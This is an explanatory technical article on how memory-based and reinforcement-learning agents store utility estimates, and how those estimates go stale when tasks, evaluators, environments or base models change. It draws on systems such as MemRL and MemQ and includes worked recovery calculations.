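# Stationarity assumptions in deployed learning agents: what happens to stored value estimates when tasks, evaluators or users change

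## How agents learn and store values, and what they assume

An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses an action. A learning agent also receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and uses past rewards to make better choices. Many learning agents do this by storing value estimates, which are learned predictions of the reward from taking an action, or using a stored item, in a given situation. For example, a customer-support agent might store 0.8 for one troubleshooting script and 0.4 for another because the first has solved the problem twice as often. When the next customer reports the same problem, the agent picks the first script.

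In choosing this way, the agent uses past results to predict future ones. This is sound if the probabilities of tasks, outcomes and rewards do not change over time, an assumption known as stationarity. A change in these probabilities, sudden or slow, is a shift (many papers write "drift"), and a period during which they stay roughly constant is a regime. Suppose the company replaces the product and the old script now solves very little. The agent still holds 0.8 for that script. The 0.8 is now a stale value, meaning one that was right in an earlier regime but is wrong in the present one.

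Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that studies learning from reward. Its simplest estimate of an action's value is the average of all the rewards that followed that action. If the reward probabilities stay constant, a condition called stationarity, this average approaches the true expected reward as the number of trials grows. But an agent only collects trials for the actions it takes. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it may drop a good action after two unlucky tries and never learn that the action was good. Most methods therefore include some exploration, in which the agent sometimes tries actions with lower estimates. Under stationarity, exploration can taper off once the estimates are good. In a changing environment it has to continue, since an action that was worse last month may be better now.

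### Where agents keep their values

The simplest way to store value estimates is in a table with one number for each situation or action. A program that plays a game with too many positions for a table stores its estimates in the weights of a neural network. Each adjustment to the weights changes the estimates for many similar positions at once, and only further training can correct those estimates.

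Agents built on large language models often keep their value estimates outside the network. Retraining a large model is expensive and can damage its existing skills, so many developers freeze the weights and give the agent an external memory. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian et al., 2026), a survey of such designs, defines agent memory as an external repository that connects the frozen knowledge in the weights with a changing environment. Each memory entry records past experience that the agent can retrieve into its context, the text that the model reads before it acts. The language model that reads and acts is called the base model, and a value estimate attached to a memory entry or a skill is called a stored utility.

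Several current systems store utility as little more than a count. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues give their agent a playbook of short strategy notes, each with counters for how often the agent has marked it helpful or harmful. The language model marks the notes while it solves new problems, so replacing the model would also change the grader. The agent in *RefCon* (2026) computes an average utility for each entry from its past usefulness and number of retrievals. It removes an entry if the average is below a threshold and the entry has been retrieved a minimum number of times. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) likewise tracks the utility of each experience during reuse and periodically removes those with low utility.

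*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a research agent with a library of skills. The system records how often the agent selected each skill and how often that skill was present when an iteration produced a new best result. A separate promotion agent reads these statistics and turns some skills into standing rules, which appear in every later prompt to the coding model. Once a skill becomes a rule, the system collects no new data on how the agent performs without it.

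A ratio of such counts is a lifetime average, so it gives a success from the first week the same weight as a failure from yesterday. Equal weighting is right under stationarity but poor after a shift.

Some deployed products don't learn values. In January, GitHub (2026) reported that its Copilot coding agent loads the most recent memories for a code repository at the start of each session. Those memories can go out of date, but they have no learned scores that could distort their ranking.

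### MemRL step by step

In *MemRL*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace the counts with an update rule from reinforcement learning and state what the rule assumes. Their system leaves the base model's weights unchanged and learns only which memory entries to retrieve.

MemRL stores each entry as a triplet of intent, experience and utility. The intent is the task request, which an embedding model has converted into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The experience is a summary of the agent's attempt at that task, whether it succeeded or failed. The utility, written Q, is a number that estimates the reward from using this experience on similar requests. It starts at 0.

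One of the published entries came from a failed attempt to change the settings of an SSH server, the program that accepts remote logins. The agent had used the text-editing command sed, which left some settings unchanged because their lines were commented out. The entry records the cause and a remedy, which is to handle commented lines explicitly. The agent later used this entry in 19 attempts, and all of them succeeded.

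When a new task arrives, MemRL retrieves entries in two phases. It first compares the new request with every stored intent and keeps the most similar ones, five or ten depending on the benchmark, as long as they pass a similarity threshold. If nothing passes, the base model works without memory. MemRL then ranks the surviving candidates by

score = (1 − lambda) × similarity + lambda × Q

after converting similarity and Q to z-scores, which express how many standard deviations a number lies from the mean. Zhang and colleagues set lambda to 0.5, so similarity and utility count equally. The top three or five candidates go into the base model's context.

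The base model then attempts the task and an evaluator scores the result. The evaluator is whatever produces the reward, such as a test suite, a model acting as judge or a person. MemRL updates every entry that was in the context by the rule

Q_new = Q_old + alpha(r − Q_old)

where r is the reward and alpha is the step size, the fraction of the gap between the old estimate and the new reward that one update closes. The experiments used an alpha of 0.3 throughout. Suppose a fresh entry contributes to a success, another success, a failure and a third success, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its utility goes from 0 to 0.3, then 0.51, 0.36 and 0.55. Recent rewards weigh more than old ones, so the rule already forgets a little, unlike a lifetime average.

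Finally, a language model summarises the new attempt, and MemRL stores the summary as another triplet with a utility of 0.

### How well the utilities worked on fixed tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested MemRL on four benchmarks: BigCodeBench (programming), Lifelong Agent Bench (operating-system and database tasks), ALFWorld (a simulated household that the agent navigates by text) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions). The agent went through the same tasks ten times. The main baseline was MemP, a memory system that uses heuristics to retrieve memories and stores no learned utilities. The table shows the share of tasks solved in the final pass.

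| Benchmark | No memory | MemP | MemRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 48.5% | 57.8% | 59.5% |
| Operating-system tasks | 67.4% | 73.6% | 78.8% |
| Database tasks | 86.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| ALFWorld | 77.7% | 88.5% | 94.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 35.7% | 52.2% | 57.0% |
| Average | 63.1% | 73.6% | 77.2% |

MemP already provides most of the gain over no memory. The learned utilities add 3.6 points on average, with the largest gain in ALFWorld, where tasks resemble each other most. Zhang and colleagues separately froze the finished memory and gave the agent tasks it had not seen. MemRL solved 79.4% of them on average and MemP 76.6%. They also varied lambda and got the best results at 0.5. Performance levelled off early with similarity alone and became erratic with utility alone.

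The utilities predicted success well, with a linear correlation of 0.861 with observed success rates. When the researchers sorted memories into bins by utility, tasks succeeded 21.5% of the time in the lowest bin and 88.1% in the highest. About 12% of the entries in the highest bin were records of failures, like the SSH note, so the utility reflects more than whether the original attempt worked. *MemQ* (2026), a later system with learned utilities, had a weaker correlation of 0.640 between the utility of the top-ranked memory and success over 480 runs of a different benchmark. The two figures are hard to compare because MemQ's correlation is with the outcomes of single runs, which are noisier than success rates.

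These results come from one regime, in which the task set and grading stayed the same from pass to pass. The base model on each benchmark also stayed the same, except in a test where the researchers moved a finished memory to other models. In some of the published case studies, an entry later succeeded on a task worded identically to the one that produced it.

*RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same update rule and separates two quantities. An entry's observational utility is the average reward when the entry is in the context. Its marginal utility is the expected reward with the entry minus the expected reward without it, everything else held equal. The update rule estimates observational utility, so an entry that the agent happens to retrieve for easy tasks, or alongside a very good entry, gets a high value even if it does not help. The paper calls this the memory-reward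 trap and shows that more feedback does not fix it, because extra trials reduce the noise in the estimate but not the gap between the two utilities.

A correlation of 0.861 shows that high-utility entries accompany success, but not how much of the success they cause. In a stable setting this may matter little, because the conditions that accompanied an entry's past successes recur. After a shift they may not, and a utility estimate that depended on them is then no longer justified, even if the entry's content is still correct.

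### What the convergence theorem proves

In Appendix A.1 of the MemRL paper, Zhang and colleagues list the conditions under which they can prove that utilities converge: the base model's parameters and the evaluator's criteria stay fixed, and tasks come from a fixed distribution over a fixed dataset. Under these conditions, the expected reward for using a memory entry m on a task s is a constant, beta(s,m).

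Theorem A.1 then says that the expected value of Q approaches beta(s,m). The proof takes a few lines. Let e be the error, Q minus beta(s,m). Substituting this into the update rule gives

e_new = (1 − alpha) × e_old + alpha × (r − beta(s,m))

The last term is zero on average, because beta(s,m) is by definition the average reward. Each update therefore multiplies the expected error by 1 − alpha, so after t updates (1 − alpha)^t of the initial expected error remains. With alpha at 0.3, about 17% remains after five updates and 3% after ten.

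The stored value converges only in expectation and keeps moving, because each new reward shifts it by 30% of the gap between the reward and the stored value. Zhang and colleagues show that its variance approaches alpha/(2 − alpha) times the variance of the reward, or about 0.18 times at their setting of alpha = 0.3. For an entry that succeeds half the time, with rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is roughly 0.21. Two entries with true values of 0.5 and 0.6 will therefore often be in the wrong order, even if the environment never changes.

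The theorem also requires the pair of task and entry to be "updated infinitely often". The t in the formula counts updates of that pair, not calendar time. An entry that the agent never retrieves keeps its number indefinitely.

This condition is hard to meet in practice. In the system Zhang and colleagues describe, each attempt adds one entry to memory and updates at most three or five older ones. If the memory starts empty, entries average at most three or five updates each, however long the agent runs. The updates are also unevenly spread. One entry in the operating-system experiments went into the context 94 times, so many others must have had hardly any feedback. Because retrieval favours entries with high utilities, an entry that does badly early on tends to lose the chance to raise its utility.

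Some systems permanently delete entries whose estimated utility has fallen. *AdMem* (2026) ranks procedural entries by the product of utility and similarity, so an entry whose utility falls stops being retrieved, and the system then evicts it for lack of use. Eviction keeps the memory small, and the paper attributes much of managed memory's advantage over unmanaged memory to forgetting. But an entry gets no further trials even if its utility fell through bad luck or it would be useful again under later conditions.

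*Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also presents a method that learns from stored experience without changing weights, relies on a condition similar to MemRL's. Its proofs allow the agent's own policy to change over time, but they assume that the change is slow and that the number of samples for each action grows without limit.

When Yang and colleagues increased exploration by making the agent try rarely used memories more often, more entries received feedback but task performance fell. Weakly relevant entries appeared in the context of successful runs, received part of the reward and rose in the ranking. The researchers instead replaced the ever-growing list with a fixed set of four slots per task, which raised the amount of feedback per stored utility about sixfold.

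The theorem faces another difficulty because MemRL puts several entries into the context together and gives them all the same reward. The expected reward for one entry on a task therefore depends on which other entries accompany it, and those change as the memory grows. Even if the model, evaluator and tasks are fixed, beta(s,m) is constant only once the selection of accompanying entries stops changing.

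If the evaluator adopts a stricter standard, one of the listed conditions fails. There is no longer a single beta(s,m) for the estimate to approach, so the theorem's guarantee no longer covers the stored values, and nothing in MemRL's update rule detects this. The method does not necessarily break down, because the update rule keeps moving each value toward current rewards, at a speed that depends on the step size and on how often the agent retrieves the entry.

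### The two factors behind a stored utility

Theorem A.1 concerns a pair, one task and one entry. MemRL stores only one utility per entry, and the agent uses each entry on many tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore give a second formula for the long-run value of an entry m:

value of m = sum over tasks s of E[r|s,m] × Pr(s|m)

The sum runs over all tasks similar enough to the entry's intent for the agent to retrieve it. The reward factor, E[r|s,m], is the expected reward when the agent uses entry m on task s. The task-mix factor, Pr(s|m), is the probability that the task is s, given that the agent has retrieved m. The stored utility approaches an average of how well the entry works on each kind of task, weighted by how often the agent uses it there.

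Suppose an entry about reading log files has an expected reward of 0.9 on log searches and 0.3 on configuration tasks, and 80% of its uses are log searches. Its long-run value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78. If a stricter evaluator cuts the expected reward on log searches to 0.5, the value should fall to 0.46. If the evaluator stays the same but new users send mostly configuration tasks, so that log searches make up only 20% of uses, the value should fall to 0.42. If both changes happen, it should fall to 0.34. In each case, the stored value stays at 0.78 until new rewards lower it.

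The values of 0.46 and 0.42 are nearly the same but have different causes. The entry earns less on log searches under the stricter evaluator. The new mix of tasks changes only the average, and the entry works as well as before on each kind of task. An agent that stored a separate utility for each kind of task would need no correction in the second case, but it would estimate each utility from fewer rewards.

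*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) provides independent support for the view that a memory's usefulness depends on the combination of memory and task. It compared answers to questions about web agents' past sessions, with and without particular memories in otherwise identical contexts. Whether a memory helped also depended on whether its stored form had kept the content the task needed. The reader in this study answered questions in a single call and did not act in an environment, so the result applies to agents like MemRL only by analogy.

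Zhang and colleagues also argue that the task-mix factor settles on its own, even though utilities affect which entries the agent retrieves, and retrieval affects which rewards update the utilities. They describe ranking and updating as alternating steps that both raise a single objective, and they conclude that the system must reach a stable point. This argument is weaker than Theorem A.1. The objective includes the utilities with a positive sign, so correcting an inflated utility lowers it, and it is not guaranteed to rise at every step as the argument requires. Like the theorem, the argument also assumes a fixed task distribution.

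*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt through their context while their weights stay fixed. It defines non-stationarity as change over time in the decision process that alters which accumulated evidence remains valid for choosing actions. The sources it lists include changes in the reward specification, how the environment responds to actions, what the agent can observe, what its actions mean, preferences and safety requirements, the distribution of tasks, and the behaviour of whichever agent produced the stored data. The table applies this list to a memory like MemRL's and adds sources that come from the memory system itself.

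| What changes | Example | Factor affected |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | A judge model gets a new grading prompt | Reward |
| Environment | A software library changes its interface | Reward |
| Actions or observations | A command takes different arguments, or a tool returns less detail | Reward |
| Base model | A new version follows the same entry differently | Reward |
| Tasks | A team moves from bug fixes to data migration | Task mix |
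| Users who only send requests | A product opens in a new market | Task mix |
| Users who also grade | New customers ask for other things and rate by other standards | Both |
| Embedding model | The same request brings up different entries | Both |
| Growing memory | New entries compete with old ones and accompany them | Both |

A new embedding model affects both factors because it changes which tasks an entry is retrieved for and which other entries are retrieved with it. Users who grade are a special case among the outside causes because the arrival of a new group changes the tasks and the grading standard at once.

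Run and Ding also distinguish shifts by how they unfold and how visible they are. A reward can switch suddenly, or an environment can change gradually. An old regime can also return, making memories that had become misleading useful again. The agent may receive an explicit sign of the new regime, such as a task description, or may have to infer the change from its rewards.

The hidden cases are difficult to handle when memory retrieval starts with text similarity. Luo and colleagues point out that outdated knowledge often fails without any overt sign and can be factually wrong while remaining highly relevant in meaning. An entry about an old version of a library still matches a request about that library, so it passes MemRL's similarity threshold as easily as it did before the change. Its rank then depends on a utility learned under the old version.

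## How a stored value becomes wrong, and how slowly it recovers

How quickly a stored utility recovers from a shift depends on the step size, the number of uses, and whether the old value is too high or too low. The direction of the error matters because a low value can stop the agent from using the entry at all.

### After an abrupt change

Take an entry that solves its tasks 90% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and suppose its utility has settled at 0.9. A new software release then cuts its true success rate to 0.3, so the stored value is 0.6 too high. New rewards now average 0.3, and each update under MemRL's rule multiplies the expected gap by 1 − alpha. After n updates,

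expected gap = 0.6 × (1 − alpha)^n

With alpha at 0.1, the gap is 0.54 after one update and 0.21 after ten. It first drops below 0.05 after 24.

A plain average recovers far more slowly. If the agent had used the entry 100 times before the change, those uses contributed about 90 successes. After n further uses the expected average is (90 + 0.3n)/(100 + n), and the gap is

expected gap = 60/(100 + n)

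Suppose an entry's mean reward falls from 0.9 to 0.3 after 100 uses. A sample average needs 1,100 more uses to come within 0.05 of the new mean, and after 24 uses it is still 0.78. The delay grows with the number of earlier uses, so an entry with 1,000 of them would need 11,000 more. A constant step size of 0.1 needs 24 updates in both cases, because the size of its correction doesn't depend on how many rewards came before.

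An agent often needs only to rank its entries correctly, which takes less time than correcting the stale value fully. If a rival entry is correctly valued at 0.6, the stale value is expected to fall below it after 7 updates with alpha at 0.1, or after 101 with the plain average.

Systems that delete entries by their average utility, as RefCon does, have the same delay. With a deletion threshold of 0.5, the entry in this example would be used about 200 more times before it was deleted, and about 140 of those uses would fail.

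### Speed against noise

A larger step size shortens the recovery. With alpha at 0.3, MemRL's setting, the expected gap falls below 0.05 after 7 updates instead of 24. But it also makes each stored value noisier, because the value's variance is the reward variance times alpha/(2 − alpha), which grows with alpha. For an entry that succeeds 30% of the time, the reward variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the stored value's standard deviation is 0.11 with alpha at 0.1 and 0.19 with alpha at 0.3.

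If two entries have true values of 0.5 and 0.6 and the noise is roughly normal, the worse entry has the higher stored value about 27% of the time with alpha at 0.1 and about 37% of the time with alpha at 0.3.

Under gradual change, the stored value trails behind the true one. Suppose the true value falls by delta between one use and the next. Each update shrinks the gap to (1 − alpha) times its size, and the next fall adds delta. The gap stops growing when the two effects balance:

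gap = (1 − alpha) × gap + delta, so gap = delta/alpha

If the true value falls by 0.005 per use, the estimate's lag settles at 0.05 when alpha is 0.1 and at 0.017 when alpha is 0.3. With a plain average, the lag keeps growing as long as the decline continues. After 100 uses at a constant success rate and 100 more during the decline, the true value has fallen by 0.5 but the average has fallen by only about 0.13.

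| | alpha = 0.1 | alpha = 0.3 | Plain average, 100 earlier uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses until the expected gap is within 0.05, after a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 | 24 | 7 | 1,100 |
| Lag while the true value falls by 0.005 per use | 0.05 | 0.017 | Keeps growing |
| Standard deviation at a success rate of 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.01 after 1,100 more uses |

The best step size makes the sum of the squared lag and the noise variance as small as possible:

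mean squared error = (delta/alpha)² + alpha/(2 − alpha) × reward variance

With a reward variance of 0.21, an alpha of 0.1 is best when the true value moves by about 0.008 per use, as in a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 over roughly 80 uses. An alpha of 0.3 is best when the value moves by about 0.04 per use, or the same fall over roughly 14 uses. For slower changes, an alpha of 0.3 adds more error from noise than it removes from lag. No single alpha suits both a library that changes overnight and a user base that changes over a year.

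A constant step size makes estimates noisier, but it can be useful even when nothing shifts. In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, Sutton, Koop and Silver compared algorithms that keep following the currently best solution with algorithms that converge to a fixed one. Tracking did better than any converging algorithm could on a small stationary problem called Black and White, and they found the same advantage in reinforcement learning for the board game Go. Something similar may hold for stored utilities if tasks arrive in runs, such as a week of log searches followed by a week of configuration work. An estimate that follows the current run can then predict the next reward better than the correct long-run average.

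### Recovery takes updates, not days

With alpha at 0.1, an entry that the agent uses 20 times a day comes within 0.05 of its new value in a little more than a day, while one it uses once a week takes 24 weeks. If the agent instead kept a plain average that already included 100 uses, the weekly entry would take about 21 years.

Entries in MemRL average only a few updates, often too few to correct a large error. But a little-used entry rarely has a very high value, because it starts at 0 and needs seven successes in a row to pass 0.9. The badly overvalued entries are therefore mostly those the agent used often. They recover quickly if the agent keeps using them often, but slowly if the change that made them wrong also made matching requests rare.

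For a value that gets no updates at all, the possible error grows with time. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, derive a bound for this case as part of their analysis of deliberate forgetting. If the true value changes by at most Delta per time step and the agent last updated its estimate tau steps ago, then without forgetting

error now ≤ error at the last update + Delta × tau

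If the true value moves by up to 0.002 a day, an estimate that starts out correct can be off by 0.4 after 200 days without use. Regular updates would have kept the lag at delta/alpha.

Q-learning, a standard method, updates an action's value only when the agent takes that action, so the speed at which it learns the value depends on how often the agent chooses the action. Abdallah and Kaisers (2016), in *Addressing Environment Non-Stationarity by Repeating Q-learning Updates*, call this dependence "policy-bias". In a test with two actions, one always giving a reward of 1 and the other −1, they compared Q-learning with an ideal learner that updates both values at every step. Q-learning's estimates were closest to the ideal when the agent chose each action half the time. The estimates grew rapidly worse as the agent favoured one action more, and a higher step size did not remove the problem.

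Abdallah and Kaisers repeat each update in inverse proportion to the probability of choosing the action. If the agent takes an action 10% of the time, it applies each update for that action ten times. This amounts to a single update with a larger step size, 1 − (1 − alpha)^10, or 0.65 when alpha is 0.1. The estimates for all actions then adjust at about the same speed per unit of time, but those for rare actions are noisier. They found that this outperformed ordinary Q-learning in noisy, changing environments. The method does not carry over directly to MemRL, which always takes the top-ranked entries. An entry outside the top group has a selection probability of zero, so it has no updates to repeat.

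### Why values that are too low last longer

Suppose two entries, A and B, match the same kind of request, and the agent always uses the one with the higher stored value. A's stored value is 0.8 and B's is 0.5, and both are correct. Alpha is 0.1.

In one scenario, A's true success rate falls to 0.3. The agent keeps choosing A, and the failures lower A's expected value below 0.5 after 9 uses, when the agent switches to B. Using A instead of B for those 9 attempts led to about two extra failures. With a plain average over 100 earlier uses, the switch would take 151 attempts and cause about 30 extra failures. Either way, the error is only partly corrected, because the agent stops trying A once its value falls below B's. A's value stays at about 0.49, which is still 0.19 too high, and this matters again if B later gets worse.

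In the other scenario, A's true success rate stays at 0.8 while B's rises to 0.95, perhaps because a new release fixed the tool that B relies on. The agent keeps choosing A, which succeeds 80% of the time, matching its stored value, so the rewards don't reveal that B has improved. B's stored value stays at 0.5 indefinitely, and the agent loses 15 successes in every 100 tasks.

Eleven uses of B would be enough to lift its expected value above 0.8, and those uses have to come from exploration. If the agent picks at random on 5% of tasks, it tries B on 2.5% of all tasks, so 11 uses take about 440 tasks. If it picks at random on 1% of tasks, they take 2,200. More exploration shortens the wait, but the agent also tries entries that really are bad more often.

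Because of this asymmetry, the visible failures after a shift are a poor measure of the damage. Overvalued entries cause failures that someone may notice, but undervalued entries cause only missed improvements, which do not appear in any log of the agent's attempts. Abdallah and Kaisers note that a policy of always taking the highest estimate can be arbitrarily bad if the best action starts with a low value.

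MemRL's design makes the lockout less severe in two ways. It puts several entries into the context together, so an undervalued entry can be used without ranking first. It also ranks entries partly by similarity, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the exploratory part of the score, so an undervalued entry can still be retrieved when a new request closely resembles the one that produced it. But similarity does not favour entries that have gone untried for a long time, so an entry that is both undervalued and only moderately similar to current requests may never be retrieved again.

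### How a wrong value affects other values

In MemRL, a stale entry can also distort the values of other entries in the same context, because all of them receive the same reward. Suppose a good entry with a utility of 0.8 shares a context with an overvalued entry whose advice now makes the attempt fail. With alpha at 0.3, one failure lowers the good entry's utility to 0.56, and a second lowers it to 0.39. The good entry may then drop out of the top group and stay undervalued, even after the agent stops using the entry that caused the failures.

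The error can also spread through the content of memory, because MemRL summarises every attempt as a new entry, including attempts that followed outdated advice. Zhang and colleagues warn that wrongly learned high utilities can quickly become entrenched and spread faulty behaviour. They are mainly concerned with evaluators that pass bad work, but a change of regime can make utilities wrongly high even when the evaluator is not at fault. They also point out that an operator can delete contaminated entries without changing the other entries' utilities, although the operator would still have to find the later entries that repeat the bad advice.

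Errors spread more directly when a method computes one value from another. This is common in tasks with several steps, where the reward may come only at the end. A temporal-difference update moves the value of a step toward

r + gamma × (value of the next step)

where r is the immediate reward and gamma, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Using one estimate as part of the target for another is known as bootstrapping. The agent can learn about early steps without waiting for the final result, but the early values are then only as current as the later ones.

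In a three-step task with a reward only at the end, the success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.3. Alpha is 0.1 and gamma is 1. In each attempt, the agent updates each step's value as it leaves that step. It updates the last step's value directly from the reward, so that step's expected value is within 0.05 of the correct value after 24 attempts. It updates the middle step's value from the last step's value, which is still falling, so the middle step takes 40 attempts to get that close. The first step takes 55, and after 24 attempts its value is still about 0.64. An agent that compares first steps to decide which plan to start would keep choosing this plan long after its final step had a low value.

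Q-learning is also biased toward values that are too high. Its target uses the value of the highest-valued action available in the next state. If that value is stale and too high, it enters the target for every step that leads to that state. A stale value that is too low does not enter the target as long as another action has a higher value.

MemRL avoids all of this by treating each task as a single decision. Zhang and colleagues present the temporal-difference rule as an option but drop its next-step term, so each utility depends only on observed rewards.

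#### Old experience in replay buffers

Agents that store values in a neural network often train on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. Each transition records a situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation. After a shift, many of these records still describe the old environment.

When an agent learns from a replay buffer, more updates cannot fully correct a stored value while the buffer still holds old transitions. Suppose the buffer holds 100,000 transitions and the agent has collected 10,000 of them since the success rate fell from 0.9 to 0.3. The average reward in the buffer is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. Training on random samples moves the estimate toward 0.84, however long it continues. The average reaches 0.3 only when new transitions have replaced all the old ones.

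Störck and colleagues tested several such agents in six changing environments. In one of them, MountainCar, an underpowered car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill, and the researchers reduced the engine's power over a million training steps. One standard agent, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), came to greatly overestimate the value of positions near the goal. A variant designed to reduce overestimation only partly corrected this. The overestimation disappeared when the researchers limited the range of the network's activations. They attribute the overestimation to unusually prolonged bootstrapping.

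The comparison also included PPO, which learns only from recent experience and so has no outdated transitions to replay. PPO had the highest average return in three of the six environments, but it failed to learn in another, and in a fifth its performance fell sharply late in training. Dropping old data was therefore not enough to make an agent reliable. Störck and colleagues suggest that DQN's general failure to adapt came from an exploration schedule not designed for change. The experiments therefore do not show how much of the damage came from the replay buffer alone.

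### Inherited values in MemQ

*MemQ* brings bootstrapping into an external memory, based on the observation that memories help to create other memories. When the agent retrieves entries for a task and then writes a new entry about its attempt, MemQ records the retrieved entries as the new entry's parents. Over time, these records form a graph in which each entry can have several parents.

MemQ uses this graph in three ways. It first gives a new entry the average utility of its parents, whatever the outcome of the attempt. It then computes an error for each parent:

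error = r + gamma × Q(new entry) − Q(parent)

A parent thus gets credit for both the reward and the value of the memory it helped create. MemQ then passes the same error back to the parent's own ancestors, up to four generations, multiplying it at each generation by gamma × lambda, where lambda is a second number between 0 and 1. With the settings for the operating-system tasks (gamma 0.5, lambda 0.7), each grandparent of the new entry receives 35% of the error and each great-grandparent about 12%.

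This helps on fixed tasks. Across five benchmarks of interaction, coding and agentic work, MemQ solved an average of 56.2% of held-out tasks, compared with 53.2% for MemRL. When the researchers kept the parents' update but stopped passing errors to earlier ancestors, held-out success fell by 8.6 points on a coding benchmark, 4.4 on function calling and 4.9 on data science. All of these runs repeated the same training tasks under the same grading, so they measure the benefit of shared credit only under fixed conditions.

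After a shift, the same links slow the correction. In the published algorithm, the new entry still has its inherited value when MemQ computes the parents' error. If all the parents have the same utility Q, the new entry has it too, and the error becomes r − (1 − gamma) × Q. The effective step size for a stale value is then alpha × (1 − gamma) instead of alpha. With alpha at 0.3, shrinking a gap to one-twelfth of its size, for example from 0.6 to 0.05, takes 7 updates when gamma is 0, 16 when it is 0.5 and 82 when it is 0.9. *MemQ* used a gamma of 0.9 for the data-science tasks.

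MemQ also updates a stored value less often than the agent uses it. It averages each entry's errors over a full pass through the tasks and applies the result once at the end. Averaging reduces noise, but an entry used 50 times in a pass still moves only one step. The correction needs 82 steps, so it would take 82 passes, and the data-science experiment ran for 10.

Passing errors to ancestors can correct their values or distort them. An undervalued entry that the agent no longer retrieves can still rise if its descendants do better than expected, which partly removes the lockout. But the error passed to an ancestor is computed from the descendant's value, not the ancestor's, so if a stale descendant does worse than its value predicts, an ancestor with a correct value falls as well. The paper proves that these distortions eventually vanish and the values converge, but only for a fixed set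 of recorded attempts and a fixed graph. A deployed memory keeps adding entries, and a shift changes the rewards that the proof holds constant.

The starting value matters too, because an entry that starts low may never be tried. *MemQ* compared three starting values on the coding benchmark. Held-out success was 51.4% with the parents' average, 45.7% with a fixed 0.5 and 34.3% with 0. The ordering was the same on function calling, with a spread of five points. These results fit the asymmetry, particularly since the agent's exploration rate was zero on the coding tasks and 1% on function calling, but they are weak evidence for it. The coding test has only 35 held-out problems, so the 17-point difference is six problems, and starting at 0 also lowers the targets for the parents. The parents' average worked best on fixed tasks, but after a shift it gives new entries a starting value learned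 under the old conditions.

### The cost of keeping all values current

Updating an agent's values could take a great deal of computation even if the agent knew exactly what had changed and had no noise to average out. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) studies a decision problem with S possible situations, A actions and a limit of H steps. An adversary makes a long series of changes, each to a single action in a single situation, for example by moving some probability from one possible next situation to another. After every change, the algorithm must again give a good approximation of the best achievable total reward from the starting point.

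They prove that in the worst case, the average time per change must be close to S × A × H, which is nearly proportional to the size of the whole problem. Handling one local change can therefore take almost as long as starting again, because it can alter the value of every situation that leads to the changed one, and with it the best choice in each.

The result depends on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely accepted but unproved conjecture that, for a standard family of logic problems, no method is substantially faster in the worst case than trying every combination. Papadimitriou and Peng show that a faster way to keep values current would also give a faster way to search two large collections of sets for a pair in which one set contains the other. If the conjecture is true, no such faster search exists. The theorem concerns worst cases, so updating values after a typical change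 may take much less computation. It does not cover values approximated by a neural network, though Papadimitriou and Peng expect a similar result there.

Stored values are much easier to update when actions are added than when existing actions change. For the case where actions are only added, Papadimitriou and Peng give an algorithm whose time per change depends on the number of steps and the required accuracy, not on the number of situations. A new action can only raise the best achievable value, so the algorithm can ignore small increases and propagate only large ones. When an existing action changes, values can also fall, and this shortcut fails. Even when actions are only added, keeping the values almost exact again takes a lot of computation.

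The theorem has little direct bearing on a memory like MemRL's, because each utility is a separate number that can be corrected without recalculating the others. It applies more to agents that plan over many steps with linked values. MemQ lies between the two, since it links its values but follows the links for only four generations and does not compute the best achievable reward. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm receives an exact description of each change as it happens, which deployed agents usually lack.

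## When the tasks, the environment or the agent's own model change

A deployed agent usually has to infer from its rewards that something has changed, and different changes can look alike. Users may send a different mix of tasks. The same task may have different consequences, for example because a button on a website has moved. Or the developer may replace the base model, so that the new model reads entries written for the old one.

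A new mix of tasks changes only the task-mix factor of a stored utility. When the environment changes so that actions have different consequences, the reward factor changes, usually only for entries that involve the changed part of the environment. A new base model can change the reward factor of every entry at once.

Most experiments on these changes use memories that store only text or records of past actions. These experiments show whether old content still helps, but not whether a learned utility is still accurate.

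### A different mix of tasks

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) did use stored utilities to decide which records to delete. They tested an agent that wrote code to answer questions about medical records, one that planned a self-driving car's path, and one that identified attacks on a network. Each agent retrieved records of similar past attempts as examples. An evaluator scored every new attempt, and each record stored the average score of the attempts that had used it. As in RefCon, the agent deleted a record if this average was too low after a minimum number of uses.

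The evaluator was either a strict comparison of each result with the known answer or a language model acting as judge. The same evaluator decided which attempts entered the memory. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Agent | Strict, no deletion | Strict, deletion by utility | Model judge, no deletion | Model judge, deletion by utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 38.9% | 42.7% | 31.4% | 32.0% |
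| Driving | 50.9% | 51.8% | 37.0% | 34.0% |
| Network attacks | 63.3% | 67.7% | 60.7% | 53.1% |

Deletion by utility improved all three agents with the strict evaluator but made two of them worse with the model judge. Xiong and colleagues attribute the declines to the judge's limited knowledge of the tasks, which sometimes led the agents to delete good examples.

To change the mix of tasks, the researchers sorted the medical and driving tasks into three clusters of similar tasks and presented one cluster after another. The tasks and the grading stayed the same. Success rates stayed fairly close to those in a run without the reordering. On the medical tasks, deleting stored records by utility alone did worse than also deleting those the agent had rarely retrieved recently.

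Similarity-based retrieval probably helped keep the effect small. When a new cluster begins, the agent mostly retrieves records from that cluster, so stale values on other records do little harm. The experiment never returned to an earlier cluster, where the deleted records might have been useful again.

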